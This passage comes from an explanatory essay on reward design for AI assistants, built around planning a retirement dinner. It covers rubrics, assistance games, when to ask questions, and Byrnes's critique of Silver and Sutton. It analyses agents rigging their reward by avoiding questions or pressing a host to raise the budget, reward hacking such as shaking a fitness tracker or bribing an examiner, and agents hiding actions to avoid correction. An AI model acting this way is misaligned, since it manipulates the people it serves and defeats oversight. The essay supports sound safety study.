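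The programs helped most with instructions that code can check. They could add up the bills for a dinner but couldn't tell whether the food was safe. The quality of the rubrics also depends on the model that writes them. When an open model replaced GPT-5 as the author, accuracy at ranking answers fell from 77.0 to 75.0 with rubrics alone, but only from 85.1 to 84.5 with the full method.

The biggest weakness for our purposes is that a model writes the rubric from the request alone, which may not state what this particular host wants. The rubric may require a microphone for the speeches when the person retiring hates speeches. A host can read the rubric and cross out that line, whereas correcting a learned reward model is much harder. Rani and colleagues' participants interpreted specifications with high accuracy, which is a reason to hope that hosts would notice such mistakes, though checking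 30 criteria is harder than choosing among three videos.

### An assistant that is unsure of the goal

The methods described so far set the reward before the assistant starts work. In an *assistance game*, the assistant learns the goal while it helps. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal version, in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. The assistant begins with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it observes the person.

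Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced an early version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in 2016. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) explains that learning and helping at the same time lets the assistant concentrate on the uncertainties that affect its decisions. For example, it doesn't need to know the host's taste in wine if every restaurant on the list sells the same wine.

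An assistant trained this way can learn to ask questions without being told to. In experiments from *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), a simulated assistant that was unsure about an object moved to where its principal could see it and watched the response. People who worked with a trained assistant scored significantly higher than people who worked alone. These were simple simulated tasks, but the same incentive applies to an assistant that can message a host.

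Assistance games fail when the assistant misunderstands how people behave. *AvE* (2020) warns that an assistant with a wrong model of the person can infer the wrong goal and make the person do worse. For example, a polite host might accept the first restaurant in every list. If the assistant keeps listing an Indian restaurant first and treats each acceptance as a considered choice, it could become very confident that the host loves Indian food.

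*AvE* therefore proposes helping people without inferring their goals, by increasing their *empowerment*, which is roughly their ability to change their surroundings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends this idea to effects over many steps. If the host is on a long flight and can't answer questions, an empowering assistant might sensibly get three restaurants to hold a table and let the host choose later. But the host still has to choose, and giving the host more options doesn't in itself protect the guests or neighbours.

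### When to interrupt the host

Asking is often better than guessing, but answering 50 questions could be as much work for a host as organising the dinner. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats the decision to ask as a problem about the *value of information*, an idea that goes back to work by Dennis Lindley and Ronald Howard in the 1950s and 1960s. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes how an agent can estimate the value of a question. The agent considers the possible answers, works out what it would do after each one, averages the expected rewards and subtracts a penalty for asking.

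We can do this for the loud grill, using the 30% chance that the host needs quiet. If the assistant doesn't ask, the expected values are

grill: 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66

quiet restaurant: 0.70

so it books the quiet restaurant. If it asks and gets an accurate answer, it can choose the better restaurant in each case:

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.84

The question is therefore worth 0.84 − 0.70 = 0.14, before subtracting the cost of the interruption. To compare the two, we can express both in pounds. If the host values a complete success at 1,000 pounds more than a complete failure, the question is worth 140 pounds, so the assistant should ask.

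If the chance that the host needs quiet is only 3%, the assistant would book the grill if it didn't ask. Asking would be worth about 18 pounds, which might justify a text message but not a phone call during a meeting. If the choice is between two napkin colours that differ in value by 0.002, and either could be the host's favourite, asking is worth 1 pound.

This shows why the assistant shouldn't ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level. It is less certain about the napkins than about the noise, but the napkins hardly matter. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, criticise such thresholds because they need separate tuning for each task. They instead weigh the expected gain from a question against the mental effort of answering it.

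Questions are usually worth more before the assistant commits to a choice. Suppose it has already booked the quiet restaurant, and switching would reduce the value of the outcome by 0.15. If the host turns out not to mind noise, switching to the grill now gives 0.75 instead of 0.90, so the question is worth only 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, a quarter of its earlier value.

How much a question will bother a host is hard to estimate because some hosts enjoy discussing menus and others resent every message. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) avoids setting a penalty for asking and reports how well agents perform at different rates of asking for help. A developer could similarly let hosts choose how often they want to hear from the assistant. The assistant's own beliefs also affect whether it asks. If it is wrongly certain that the host doesn't mind noise, it will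 assign no value to a question about noise and never ask it.

### When the assistant can influence its own goal

In the calculation above, the host's goal was fixed and the answer only revealed it, so learning the answer could never make the assistant worse off, apart from the drawbacks of asking. If the answer instead determines what the assistant will be rewarded for, the assistant may have a reason to avoid the question or to ask someone else.

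*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who chooses a career by asking a parent, where the first answer is final. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" but only 1 if it is "doctor".

If the parents agree, but the child doesn't know what they agree on, the process is *uninfluenceable*. The right career depends only on facts about the world, and asking either parent reveals them. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the process is *riggable*, because the child can change the expected result by choosing whom to ask. The child would ask the mother even if asking her lost the child a point whichever career was right, since 9 points is still more than 1.

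A process can also be open to manipulation without being riggable. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward for winning. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to get the reward for losing instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the side whose victory earns the reward, so the expected reward function is the same. But the agent would make the switch, because losing a game deliberately is easier than winning one.

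Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid where they could visit a parent to ask which career to choose, collect money as a banker or collect a stethoscope as a doctor. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The agent avoided them and took the money, because its reward stayed an equal mixture of the banker and doctor rewards until it asked. It scored 4.9 under that mixture but −0.1 under the correct reward, where it could have scored 0.9. In another version, the agent went to ask the mother even though it could already predict her answer, because its reward would change only after it heard her.

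An assistant could avoid questions for the same reason. If it suspects that the host will insist on a live band, and the reward counts the band only after the host mentions it, the assistant gets a higher reward by not asking about music.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the reward by what people would have said if the agent had not intervened. Suppose the host will put a budget in an envelope in an hour. An assistant rewarded for following whatever is in the envelope could write the number itself. It would gain nothing by tampering if it were instead rewarded for following what the host would have written had the assistant never been switched on. However, it is hard to work out what the host would have written. They also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem because a major reason for keeping people involved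 is that they can correct a bad reward.

### Persuading the host to raise the budget

The blog post *Intuitive examples of reward function learning?* looks for everyday examples of this problem. One comment suggests a wedding planner who has to satisfy the couple within a budget. Someone replies that this sounds like ordinary optimisation under a constraint, and asks whether the planner can increase the budget. If so, the constraint becomes something the planner could try to influence.

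Suppose the best dinner for 2,000 pounds scores 0.7, the best for 3,000 pounds scores 0.9, and the reward is zero if the bill exceeds the latest budget the host agreed to. Persuading the host to spend another 1,000 pounds then raises the assistant's reward by 0.2, whether or not the host is better off. If some simulated hosts agree and others don't, GRPO will tend to reinforce the messages that got them to agree.

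Some of those messages could be legitimate. If no kitchen within the budget can safely feed the guest with the nut allergy, and the cheapest safe one costs 2,300 pounds, the assistant should tell the host. The assistant would be rigging the budget if it hid a suitable quote for 1,900 pounds, waited until the invitations had gone out to mention the problem, or asked a generous business partner instead of the host.

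The formal definition of rigging doesn't separate honest messages from misleading ones, because both can change the expected budget. We can separate them by defining the right budget as what the host would choose after seeing all the relevant quotes and having time to think. An honest message then helps to reveal that budget, and a misleading one leaves it unchanged even if the host says yes. If we instead define it as whatever the host last agreed to, any successful message changes it.

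Nobody can observe that ideal choice directly, but a judge could look for signs of rigging in the assistant's messages and the quotes it received. For example, the judge could check whether the assistant also volunteers information that might lower the budget, such as a good restaurant that would cost only 1,600 pounds.

A designer could also remove the incentive by dividing the score by the best score available for the agreed budget. The assistant then gets 0.7 ÷ 0.7 = 1 at the old budget and 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1 at the new one. This is feasible in a simulator that can calculate the best dinner for each budget. But the assistant would then have no incentive to tell the host that another 300 pounds would buy a much better evening, so the designer would have to reward useful advice separately.

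### A reward built from real-world signals

Silver and Sutton suggest a more ambitious way for users to guide rewards. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, over months or years, using *grounded* rewards that measure the consequences of their actions. Examples include exam results, profits, energy use and people's reports of pain or pleasure.

Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and outputs a single reward. The user states a broad goal, and the network chooses and combines signals to suit it. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the combination. This gives two levels of optimisation, with the agent increasing the current reward and the network changing that reward to increase the user's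 satisfaction. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning.

For our dinner, the signals might include the number of people at the tables, the bill, the food left on plates and the time guests went home. If the host later complained that nobody could hear the speeches, the network could add a measure of noise. This would suit a company that holds a dinner every week better than somebody who holds one retirement dinner, because weekly dinners would give the network many chances to correct itself.

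The essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that the proposal doesn't explain which observations should become rewards or which should take priority when they conflict. For example, guests may stay until midnight because they are enjoying themselves or because dessert hasn't been served yet.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene. But they argue that an adaptable reward could make agents safer. If an agent told to make paperclips began to cause concern, people's reactions could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

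### Byrnes's objection

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way but argues that the plan for controlling it would fail. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for a user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding human feedback doesn't solve the problem, because a sufficiently capable agent could force or manipulate people into giving good feedback.

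Byrnes makes a similar objection to the two levels of optimisation. Suppose the network can choose from a huge range of reward functions by weighting 100 signals differently. Byrnes calls this range a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every function in it would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously, a clever method for choosing among them doesn't help.

Silver and Sutton could reply that people would notice bad behaviour and correct the reward. Byrnes accepts that developers can do this today, by switching an agent off, changing its reward and trying again. The disagreement is about agents that plan well enough to expect such corrections and avoid them, perhaps by hiding what they are doing. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that a system responding to human distress would change course before it covered the world in paperclips, but he also says that much more research is needed.

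One reader replied that companies may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable systems, which would give safety researchers the tools they need. Byrnes answered that developers can probably use existing methods to train current models out of flagrant lying and cheating, but that the essay is about future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a much larger role. This seems fair, because fixing visible cheating doesn't show that developers could fix cheating an agent hides.

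In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes also expects trouble because the rewards of such agents will be computer code, not natural language. Generated rubrics partly address this, since a judge model can apply the criterion "the guests should enjoy the evening" and reject an obvious trick like the paint shaker. But the judge is also part of the reward function, and an agent can learn to exploit its mistakes.

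The snake-pit argument is less convincing for an assistant that only arranges dinners. A reward that sensibly combines attendance, cost and guests' ratings could lead to good dinners if the assistant has limited powers and people check its work. Byrnes also accepts that, because today's language models learned from human writing, their friendly behaviour is some evidence that they are not secretly hostile.

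The milder problem of rigging would remain. If the reward depends on the host's satisfaction, the assistant can raise it by arranging a better dinner, but also by lowering the host's expectations beforehand or asking for a rating just after the champagne arrives. Having someone else ask the host a week later would prevent the assistant from choosing when to ask, but not from lowering expectations.
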